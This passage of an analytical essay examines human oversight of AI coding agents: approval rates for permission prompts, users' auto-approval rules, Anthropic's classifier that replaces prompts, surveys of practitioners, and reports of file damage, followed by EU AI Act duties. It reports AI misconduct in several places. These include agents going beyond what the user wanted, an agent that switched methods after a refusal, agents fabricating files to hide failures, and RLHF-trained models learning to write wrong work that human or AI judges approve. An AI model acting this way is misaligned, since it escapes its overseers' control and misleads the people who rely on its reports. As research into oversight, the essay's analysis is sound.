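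Much of this evidence concerns permission prompts. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask users to approve individual operations while the agent runs. Such a prompt is a limited kind of fixed procedure, because it determines when a person must decide but seldom specifies what to check. Data on prompts therefore show more about how people use discretion when the timing of their decisions is fixed than about how they use checklists.

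### What an approval rate can show

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic also says that frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue. Its later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the approval rate at 97 per cent. Anthropic gives no sample or period for the 93 per cent figure and doesn't explain how it measured either number, so the difference is not evidence that users became less careful.

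Careless reviewers approve nearly everything, but so do careful reviewers whose agent rarely asks to do anything harmful. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A careful reviewer refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless requests that she would rather handle another way. A careless one approves the 10 harmful requests and refuses 30 harmless ones. Both approve 97 per cent of the requests.

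In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful requests that people refuse, and *f* the share of harmless requests that they refuse, the refusal rate is

*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*.

A company that knows only the refusal rate can work out an upper limit on *d*, the measure of good review, but not *d* itself. Reviewers who refuse 30 requests in 1,000 cannot have stopped more than 30 harmful ones, so if 60 were harmful, they missed at least half. To learn more, the company would have to randomly sample approved requests and ask experts what each one did.

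Anthropic supports its case for fatigue by comparing how often users reject commands with how often they reject plans. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which shows they are willing to object. But a plan contains many choices, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for changes, whereas a single command gives people less to disagree with, so the two rates could differ widely even if people read both with equal care. Anthropic has stronger evidence from a controlled test, in which only 13.6 per cent of 1,053 paid testers blocked a planted dangerous command, though they were not working on their own projects.

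### Rules that replace the prompts

The approval rate covers only the requests that people still see. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain shell commands automatically. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43 per cent had rules for programs such as Python, which Anthropic considers equivalent in practice to allowing any command, since a script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off.

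These rules are small protocols that users write for themselves to list what nobody needs to review. A user who has just approved a harmless Python script may decide to allow all Python scripts, including ones that nobody has read. In the invented case of the shop's database, a reviewer with such a rule might never be asked to approve running the merge script. However good her judgement, she would then miss both the delete command without a condition and the notes in the delivery field.

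People also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reproduces the findings of an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions rose from about 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent.

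Anthropic infers that experienced users stop reviewing each action and step in when they need to. That would be a skilled use of discretion, like that of the Air Force instructors who scanned their instruments in no fixed order. But users who have switched off the prompts can no longer refuse an action and have to interrupt instead, so interruptions could rise even if users were paying less attention. Some interruptions may only add information to the task. The people who reached 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

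Claude Code required approval for every action unless users changed this setting, so part of the shift may also reflect people adjusting the product to their preferences, according to the study's text as copied in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). To tell whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments, researchers would have to examine what the agent was about to do before each interruption and look for harmful actions that nobody interrupted.

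### A classifier in place of the user

In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace most of the prompts by default. In new sessions on several of its plans, an AI model called a classifier now allows or blocks actions that the user would once have been asked to approve. The classifier follows a written template with more than twenty rules about what to block, a list of exceptions, and instructions for judging whether the user authorised the action. In effect, a machine following a protocol now does part of the review that was once left to human discretion.

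Anthropic compared manual approval with approval by a classifier, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. This is some evidence that ordinary users approve harmful actions that the classifier would stop. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have given the agent different work. The comparison also leaves out every session that the safety system did not flag, and Anthropic published it to justify a change to its own product.

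In the earlier article, Anthropic reported that the classifier let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic called this arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. In most of the misses that its staff examined, the classifier recognised the danger but failed at the step that required interpretation, wrongly concluding that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code.

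The new arrangement also changes what the user has to judge. Claude Code returns to manual prompts after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Users will see fewer prompts overall, which should reduce approval fatigue, but the prompts will appear mainly in sessions where something unusual is happening. Bainbridge warned about this division of work between machine and operator. Anthropic gives no figures on how well people judge the requests that come back to them.

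Wang and colleagues treat the popularity of human approval as large-scale evidence that it is more reliable than automated judgement, but this evidence is weak because approval prompts are also easy to build and make the user responsible for the result. Anthropic's change of default shows how quickly industry practice can change. Wang and colleagues' argument that only the user knows what the user wants is stronger, and the classifier's errors about consent support it.

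### What practitioners say they read

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose several descriptions of how they handle them:

| How respondents handle permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Believe they read requests carefully | 47.7% |
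| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 107 people, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. Yet 70.1 per cent said they paid close attention to permissions, so how careful the respondents appear depends heavily on the question. People can't report details they overlooked, and someone who approves out of habit may remember having made a decision. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong views about permissions may have been more likely to take part.

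The answers are more useful for showing where people direct their attention. Of the respondents, 76.6 per cent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or obtain wider privileges, and 63.6 per cent at requests they did not expect. Two thirds said they are less likely to approve a request that does not fit the task, and 98.1 per cent said they are more willing to let an agent read files than do other things.

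These habits work as an unwritten checklist. "Is this unexpected?" is an open question that could expose a new kind of failure, but only if the request shows what is unexpected. A request to run the shop's merge script, for example, looks exactly like what the reviewer asked for. The preference for reading over writing also has a known weakness, because an agent that reads a password can leak it. Most respondents said they would never allow access to sensitive data, but they can apply that rule only if they know which files contain it.

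In the interviews, people explained why they abandon their own rules. One practitioner stopped caring about requests because they resembled earlier ones. Another said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and decided to read none of the generated code. In the survey, 31.8 per cent said that they supervise an agent less closely once it has performed reliably, which is a form of complacency. Replacing a checklist with reviewers' own judgement would leave all of these pressures in place.

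Even a careful refusal may not keep an agent within the reviewer's limits. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging with an agent. The agent then stopped asking and continued with another method, and the interviewee could not tell whether it respected the limits they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues propose that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Until tools do this, a reviewer who refuses a request has to check what the agent does next.

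Users could instead write their rules before the agent starts. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules written in advance blocked fewer of the actions that went too far than asking people to approve each action did. But when the agent asked, people explicitly approved most of those actions.

### Approvals behind reported damage

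Reports of damage show some of what happens after a bad approval. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where programmers report faults in software. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, such as a deleted home directory, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness without showing any effect.

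Zhong and colleagues count the user's review as a cause in 105 reports, alongside errors by the model and gaps in the software that runs it. In 80 of these, users had allowed the agent to act without asking them. In 31, the approval prompt did not give them enough information to decide. Some reports fall into both groups.

The 31 reports describe a problem that more careful reading might not solve, because a reviewer could read every character of a request and still not know what it would change. A request to run a Python file called "setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves everything inside the file. In another example, a user asked an agent to replace one word in a file, and the agent requested permission to run a script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the replacement and then searched the result. A checklist item requiring reviewers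 to open the file before approving would help with the "setup.py" request, but not with a program that downloads its instructions when it runs.

In the 80 reports of automatic approval, users had given up the chance to judge individual actions. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. One user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its protection against deletion so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. This also removed the protection for other files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

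These figures do not show how dangerous automatic approval is. It appears in about 28 per cent of the reports, and according to Anthropic, a quarter of Claude Code sessions started with prompts switched off. The similarity of these shares does not mean that automatic approval adds almost no risk, because one is a share of reports and the other a share of sessions. The reports also cover 13 products and an earlier period, and include weaknesses that harmed nobody. Nobody knows how many sessions ended without damage, with prompts on or off.

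Complaint data also over-represent harm that people notice. Among reports that made clear whether the user knew of the harm, 83 per cent involved users who noticed at once, 10 per cent users who found out later, and 8 per cent users who did not know. The reports in the last group came from security researchers and mostly involved stolen passwords or keys. A failure such as the shop's delayed parcels might never reach a public list, because customers would complain to the courier and nobody would connect the delay with a database script. People also don't usually publish reports about harmful requests they refused, so the collection contains almost no record of successful review.

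### Shortcuts in checking finished work

Many developers leave most of their review until the agent has finished. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 also used shortcuts. They trusted the agent's plan and its test results, skimmed its files, summaries and explanations for signs of trouble, and relied on it most when they knew least about the subject.

Glancing over a result can work well for someone who knows what normal work looks like. One developer looked through the list of functions before submitting any code and questioned any that seemed out of place. This resembles the recognition that Klein found in experienced fire commanders. But the developer also checked that the agent's actions matched its stated reasons, which catches only the errors that the agent's own account reveals.

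Relying on an agent is riskier in unfamiliar work, because the reviewer has no sense of what is normal. A developer in the study released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and became more confident when they agreed. Agreement is informative only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes, and models trained on similar material may make the same ones.

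Some developers reviewed much more thoroughly than others, depending on the consequences. One read and approved every line because colleagues on other parts of the system relied on him to know exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes whose design did not matter. A fixed protocol adjusts effort poorly in this way unless its writers have foreseen the different cases.

These interviews also contain hints that developers are less familiar with code their agents write. One developer who wanted to change a font size spent a long time working out the agent's code, and found it harder than it would have been in their own code. The developer may have been as skilled as ever and just not known this program well, but that would still make a reviewer slower to notice a fault in it. Most of the developers gave their agents small tasks, so their habits in 2025 may not reflect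 how people review the longer tasks that agents now take on.

### A laboratory that traced the agent's steps

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed biologists and computer scientists testing how well agents do ordinary laboratory work. Passi had also worked on the interviews with developers, so the two studies share a point of view.

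In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent's answer fell within the team's passing range. When the researchers traced its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

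This is direct evidence that work can meet a fixed criterion and still contain a fault that people find by looking further. The researchers recognised the fault because they knew how their field does such calculations and why. The criterion didn't cover this fault, but it wasn't a new kind of fault, since any biologist would know that one fly cannot represent a group. A better fixed check might also have exposed it. If the team had run the same test on several sets of flies, the agent would probably have picked an unrepresentative fly from one of them and failed.

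The researchers had time and a reason to trace the steps because evaluating agents was their job, but most users have neither. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, so a full review would have taken far longer than was reasonable for that question.

The laboratory used a quicker kind of check in another test, in which an agent had to classify when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. He did not need a list of possible errors, because any correct analysis would show this alternation.

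A check of this kind is as fixed as an item on a content checklist, but it covers some failures that nobody has thought of. The shop could also use one, in the form of a summary of every field that the script changes. Merging duplicate customers should not change delivery instructions, so the summary would reveal the agent's notes, whatever the reason for them. Someone still has to know enough about the business to see that delivery instructions should not appear in the summary.

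The plot could not reveal an indexing error. Some programming languages number the first item in a list as zero and others as one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can attach every label to the wrong frame of the video. The program still runs without errors, and the two lines in the plot still alternate. The researchers knew to look for this fault, but someone relying on the plot alone would have been reassured by it.

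### Call screeners with the wrong scores

An older case gives better evidence that people at work can resist a faulty system without being told about the fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From 2016, a statistical tool showed them a risk score for each case, calculated from county records. A software fault sometimes caused the tool to use wrong inputs and display the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the scores the tool should have produced.

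Screeners followed the tool's recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The approval rule therefore made disagreement harder but did not prevent it. Screeners could disagree without discovering the software fault, because they only had to notice that the score did not fit the family.

The screeners could do that because they had heard the caller's allegations, which the tool did not use, and could look up the family's history themselves. They could therefore form a judgement without the score and weigh a wrong score against it.

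The study compared the scores the tool displayed with those it should have displayed, so it does not show that the screeners' decisions were always right or that they protected more children. Screeners also followed some of the wrong scores. But they departed from the scores more often when the scores were wrong, whereas Meehl's followers would expect people to depart from a formula more or less at random.

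A person answering a permission prompt is often in a weaker position than those screeners, because the agent supplies both the command and the reason for it. The company could give the shop's reviewer something comparable by showing her which other systems read each field that the script would change. She would then learn from a source other than the agent that the parcel scheduler acts on delivery instructions, and she would find "hold until merged" much harder to dismiss.

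## Where theories of human expertise fail to transfer to AI

The call screeners in Allegheny County could judge a family without the risk score. Theories of expertise assume that kind of competence. They describe people who have done the work themselves, in a fairly stable environment, and who find out how their decisions turned out. Medicine and aviation meet these conditions often enough for the theories to be useful there. Review of AI meets only some of them, and the unmet conditions affect checklists as well as discretion.

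### Reviewers who have not done the task

A cardiologist who checks a heart tracing has read thousands of them, and an airline captain who monitors the autopilot can also land by hand. But someone may use an AI agent because she can't do the task herself. Mitchell and colleagues point out that to approve the agent's steps properly, she still has to assess each one as an expert in the task would.

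Even experts may add little when the AI is better than they are at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Doctors who could consult it had a median score of 76 per cent on a test of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for doctors without it. The model alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors had the training required by the theories, but they made poor use of a model that outscored them on the test.

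Margondai and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). They did better together when the person was the stronger partner (0.46) and worse when the AI was stronger (−0.54). Results varied widely, and most of the experiments used simple systems that predate current models. The experiments also measured average performance, and a reviewer who makes ordinary decisions slightly worse could still be worth having if she stops a rare disaster.

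Part of a reviewer's judgement doesn't depend on having done the task. Margondai and colleagues distinguish between knowing what one wants and being able to verify what one gets. The owner of the online shop may be unable to read a database script, but she knows that merging duplicate customers should not delay anyone's parcel. She can reject the script if an engineer shows her that it would cause a delay, but she would need the ability to verify to discover this from the script herself, and that ability comes largely from doing the work.

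### Cues that change with the model

The neonatal nurses whom Kahneman and Klein describe could keep using the cues they had learned, because babies with serious infections show much the same signs every year. AI models change much faster. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into an index of language models' performance. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on this index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

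Seven weeks is a realistic figure only for an organisation that always switches to the best model. The Decoder notes that the steps between successive leading models have become smaller, so these models may also share many faults.

When the model changes, how much of a reviewer's expertise remains useful depends on what she has learned. Knowledge of databases still applies, because an update that locks a table will do so whichever model wrote the script. But a reviewer who mostly knows the old model's typical errors, such as guessing a price when it can't find one, may look for faults that no longer occur and overlook new ones.

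People may learn how far to trust AI, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this objection assumes AI changes slowly enough for people to adapt. They add that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions partway through a longer plan. Their reply would be stronger if they gave measurements of how quickly people adjust to a new model.

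### What one reviewer can learn in 35 days

Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, consider immediate, accurate feedback necessary for expertise. Pilots get feedback when they land, and doctors get some when a patient fails to recover, but reviewers of AI often lack immediate, accurate feedback.

An example with invented numbers shows how little she might learn. She handles 40 cases a day for 35 working days, or seven weeks, before the model changes. A certain failure occurs once in 500 cases, and half of the occurrences ever come to light, whether through her own review or through later damage. On average, the number she learns of is

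40 × 35 × (1/500) × 0.5 = 1.4.

Nobody can form a reliable intuition from one or two examples. If the failures occur independently, about a quarter of reviewers will learn of none before the model changes, and about six in ten will learn of at most one. If each failure takes ten working days to come to light, the average number a reviewer learns of in time falls to one, because only failures from the first 25 days come to light before the change.

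The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Failure rate | Share that comes to light | Working days before the model changes | Instances she learns of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | Half | 35 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 500 | All | 35 | 2.8 |
| 1 in 500 | Half | 250 | 10 |
| 1 in 50 | Half | 35 | 14 |
| 1 in 5,000 | Half | 35 | 0.14 |

A reviewer can therefore develop an intuition for common failures, or for moderately rare ones if her organisation keeps the same model for a year. She cannot do the same for rare failures, which are also the ones searchers miss most often.

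These numbers are a good reason to distrust a reviewer's sense of which faults matter. They are a weaker reason to distrust her sense that something is odd, because in 35 days she also sees almost 1,400 cases without this failure. But she won't learn from those cases which oddities are dangerous, or how often she has dismissed a dangerous one.

Her manager can't easily tell how good she is either. About three of these failures will come to her for review in the period. Even a perfect record would be weak evidence of skill, because a reviewer who catches only half of such failures has a one in eight chance of catching all three.

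### A shared list, before and after the model changes

Suppose the reviewer belongs to a team of 20 who share one checklist. The first instance would take an average of 25 working days to be discovered if she worked alone, but about a day and a quarter with the whole team. If writing and agreeing on a new item then takes five working days, the whole team has the item before the end of the second week. About 46 of the 56 occurrences expected in the team's cases over 35 days would still be to come.

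The strongest argument for a list that follows from the feedback problem is that all 20 reviewers can learn from the first example of a failure, instead of each learning only from her own 1.4 examples. Somebody still has to recognise that first example without a list item to help her, so the team needs reviewers who read beyond the list and have the authority to report what they find.

When the model changes, the new one may never commit the fault that the checklist item describes, and the list does not cover the new model's faults. If the item takes 30 seconds per case, the team still spends nearly seven hours a day on it. Reviewers who complete the old list may also feel more confident than they should, as the medical students did when their list omitted the right diagnosis.

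The team shouldn't drop the item after a few hours without seeing the failure either. If the check never misses an instance, reviewers must examine about 1,500 cases without finding the failure to be 95 per cent sure that it now occurs in fewer than one case in 500, because (499/500)¹⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.05. One reviewer would need more than 35 days to examine that many cases, but the team would need less than two. A team can therefore keep a list current where an individual could not, but only if someone is assigned to do it. Items about the task itself, such as the condition on every delete command, need much less updating.

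### Errors that look like good work

People often show signs that a task is beyond their ability. A student who doesn't understand a question may hesitate or give a muddled answer, and one who fails at arithmetic is unlikely to manage calculus. Reviewers of human work use these signs to decide what to check.

Accuracy is harder to judge from presentation in AI output than in human work. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A model's stated confidence may not help either. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models mostly stated confidence between 80 and 100 per cent, whether or not they were right. Newer models may be better calibrated, but a reviewer would have to test that before relying on their stated confidence.

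An AI's abilities are also uneven. In one experiment that Margondai and colleagues describe, consultants using an AI completed 12.2 per cent more tasks and worked 25.1 per cent faster when the work suited the AI. On a task just beyond its abilities, their rate of correct answers was 19 percentage points lower than without it. The person doing the work has no obvious way to tell where that boundary lies.

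The tasks that AI does badly also change over time. In 2023, human respondents scored 92 per cent on a set of questions chosen to be simple for people, while GPT-4 with added tools scored 15 per cent. Later agents have done far better. Margondai and colleagues say that several of the gaps they document narrowed or closed while they were writing. A list of things AI is bad at would therefore be a poor basis for a permanent checklist.

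Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form beliefs about where a model will succeed. They define a model's performance in use as

Σ *h*(*x*)*t*(*x*),

where *h*(*x*) is the share of the work that consists of question *x*, and *t*(*x*) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. People choose *h* according to what they believe the model can do, so a better model can do worse in practice.

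In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler calculus of one variable. A user who sees that the first model is limited gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. She assumes the second can do all mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question. If she asks equal numbers of each, it gets a third wrong.

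Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of how people recruited online generalise from one of a language model's answers to another. Each person estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and literature. People's revisions followed patterns that a computer model could partly predict from the questions' text. Vafa and colleagues then compared these patterns with what real models could do. When mistakes did little harm, larger models matched people's expectations better. When mistakes were serious, the largest models did worse than smaller ones on the questions people would have given them, because people had become overconfident after seeing a few good answers.

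The models in that study are now old, and its respondents saw far less of a model's work than a full-time reviewer does. The reasoning still applies to review, because a reviewer who has just read a brilliant piece of code may skim the simple parts around it. A fixed checklist could help by making her check the backup and the delete conditions however impressive the rest looks. This is an inference, because Vafa and colleagues did not test checklists.

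### Work trained to win approval

Companies commonly train language models on people's judgements of their answers, whereas a tumour doesn't become harder to see because radiologists have learned where to look. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings, train a second model (the reward model) to predict them, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve of answers they can't check, the training may favour answers that only look right.

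Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program and could run their own tests on it. RLHF barely improved the models' correctness, but people judged the work less accurately afterwards:

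| Task | Wrong judgements before RLHF | After | Wrong work approved before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The results for programs are the most relevant to checklists. In a pilot study, students usually tested a program with two or three simple inputs, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests available. After training, incorrect programs could pass every test the students wrote. The programs had more tangled logic and fewer of the errors that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The students' habits were an unwritten checklist, which the training made less useful. A written checklist could lose its value in the same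 way if developers trained a model on approvals that reviewers gave while using it.

Later work has weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. The language model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the training mostly rewarded persuasive argument.

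When Chandna and colleagues switched to a newer model and supplied the full passages, its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. The original study's pattern of rising reward and falling correctness, a form of reward hacking, disappeared. The pattern also did not appear when they kept the newer model but restored the cuts, although accuracy then stayed close to chance. So the cuts don't always produce reward hacking, and the original result looks fragile. But the researchers retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human judges. They found less severe cuts in the programming task, which they thought might explain part of the result there.

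Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argue that such cuts are common in training software and that real judges with little time can't check a long article either. The critics are right that the study doesn't show what RLHF usually does. It is better evidence about training when judges see an explanation but not the facts behind it, a situation many reviewers of agents face.

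Newer research with automated judges suggests the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model learned from an AI evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. Accuracy rose at first but collapsed after much longer training. The reward kept rising because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that led the evaluator to answer "Yes". Including known correct answers for only 1 per cent of the training prompts prevented the collapse. People might not be fooled in the same way, but the remedy is encouraging because an organisation can more easily establish the correct answer for one case in a hundred than for all of them.

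Invented references may be another example. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to 12 versions of openly available models. Some were base models, which have learned only to predict text, and others had been post-trained to act as assistants. The fabrication rate was 4.8 per cent for the base models and 56.7 per cent for the post-trained ones. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models. An automated judge that looked only at the surface features of citations preferred the post-trained output 86 per cent of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

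Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where the temptation to fabricate was greatest, but it did not. The models might have been following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Whatever the cause, a long list of references is no sign of care. A checklist item that makes the reviewer open each reference would still work, because she would find that an invented article does not exist.

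Mitchell and colleagues fear that review could make matters worse if tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, developers treat the approvals as evidence of success, and later models produce more such summaries. They describe this as a possibility and have not measured it. If it happens, the cues that reviewers rely on would lose their value because reviewers rely on them. People can still become experts against opponents who adapt to them, as poker players do, but poker players find out within minutes whether they have won a hand.

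### More work than a person can follow

A reviewer can make an AI agent wait for permission, but she may have far more to read than the fire commanders Klein studied or pilots going through a checklist. The commanders had to decide quickly, but each was watching one fire, and two pilots go through a checklist at the speed of speech.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them, though they do not measure the gap. The size of some tasks gives an idea of it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems worked alone for weeks at a time to rebuild existing programs, some tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56 per cent. At a hypothetical 300 lines an hour, a reviewer reading with full attention would need 100 hours for a 30,000-line program.

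The reviewer in the feedback example has 12 minutes per case if she works eight hours without a break. The students in Wen and colleagues' study had ten minutes to review each short program, and they approved almost 30 per cent of the incorrect ones even when the model that wrote them had not yet been trained with RLHF.

With so little time, the reviewer cannot cover everything, whether she reads freely or follows a long checklist. Her most important decision is what to read, and the theories offer little guidance on how to choose when she can see only a small part of the work. She could ask the agent for a summary, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures by substituting other sources for ones they could not reach, or by fabricating files. The shop's summary of changed fields would be safer if ordinary software produced it, though it would show only the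 kinds of change that the software's designers chose to report.

### Where the theories still apply

Reviewing code that has fast, reliable tests comes closest to the conditions that theorists of expertise assumed. A programmer who reviews such code has usually written similar code, and most of what she knows about the language and the database stays useful when the model is replaced. She can also run a test and find out within seconds whether she was right, so she can learn from many more mistakes before the model changes. If a fault occurs once in 50 cases and the tests reveal every instance, the reviewer from the feedback example would see 28 instances in 35 days. The programmer can also change the input and watch what happens, which is the kind of free experimentation that Hatano and Inagaki thought led to adaptive expertise.

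The tests have to measure what matters, however. In *Looks Fine to Me*, code with silent defects passed every required check. In Wen and colleagues' study, the programs that misled the students came from a model rewarded for passing two simple tests. A model rewarded for passing the full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem, wrote correct programs more often, and its incorrect ones misled people far less.

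Colonoscopy with AI is an intermediate case. The doctor has done the task for years, the signs of an adenoma don't change when the software does, and she sees the same image the AI analyses. But if she and the AI both miss a growth, she may not find out for years. So she can learn to handle what the AI marks much faster than she can learn what they both miss.

The shop could bring its own reviews closer to these conditions by first running each script on a copy of the database. The engineer would learn within minutes how long the table stays locked and which fields the script changes. She would learn about the stopped deliveries only if the test also included a copy of the agent that schedules parcels, and nobody would think to include that without knowing the two systems were connected.

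## What laws and proposed review designs ask of the reviewer

The shop can decide how to review its agent's scripts. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants in the European Union will have less freedom, because the EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Act mostly describes the overseer as a person with discretion. Researchers who want reviewers to keep their judgement have proposed more specific measures, some of them fixed procedures.

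### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 obliges the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
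- stop the system safely

The power to override gives the reviewer full discretion, because the article does not limit the grounds for using it. Article 26 requires the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

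Article 14 also sets a fixed rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Where lawmakers consider this disproportionate, they can exempt police and border authorities. Requiring separate checks is sensible, since nurses whose second check of a medicine was not independent did no better than a nurse checking alone.

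In a talk summarised by Langer and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes that these duties cover only high-risk systems and only oversight during use, and that private users have no duty of oversight. The shop's coding agent would probably fall outside these duties. She also says the Act contains few technical specifications, and asks how technical standards could clarify the duties and how oversight could work for more autonomous agents.

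The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### Does proof of compliance favour forms?

An inspector can ask for a training certificate, a completed form or a log, but can't easily observe whether an overseer can doubt a system. The Act gives organisations some reason to focus on such records. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Providers can leave some oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and a cautious provider may well write them as a checklist.

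This is a prediction, since the duties do not yet apply, but a similar pattern exists in voluntary certification. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) observe in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that audits under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, check whether management processes exist but not whether staff understand their work. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold this certification.

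Too few records can also be a problem. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, a government auditor found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so. Similarly, without logs of AI review, nobody can sample the approved actions to find out what reviewers missed.

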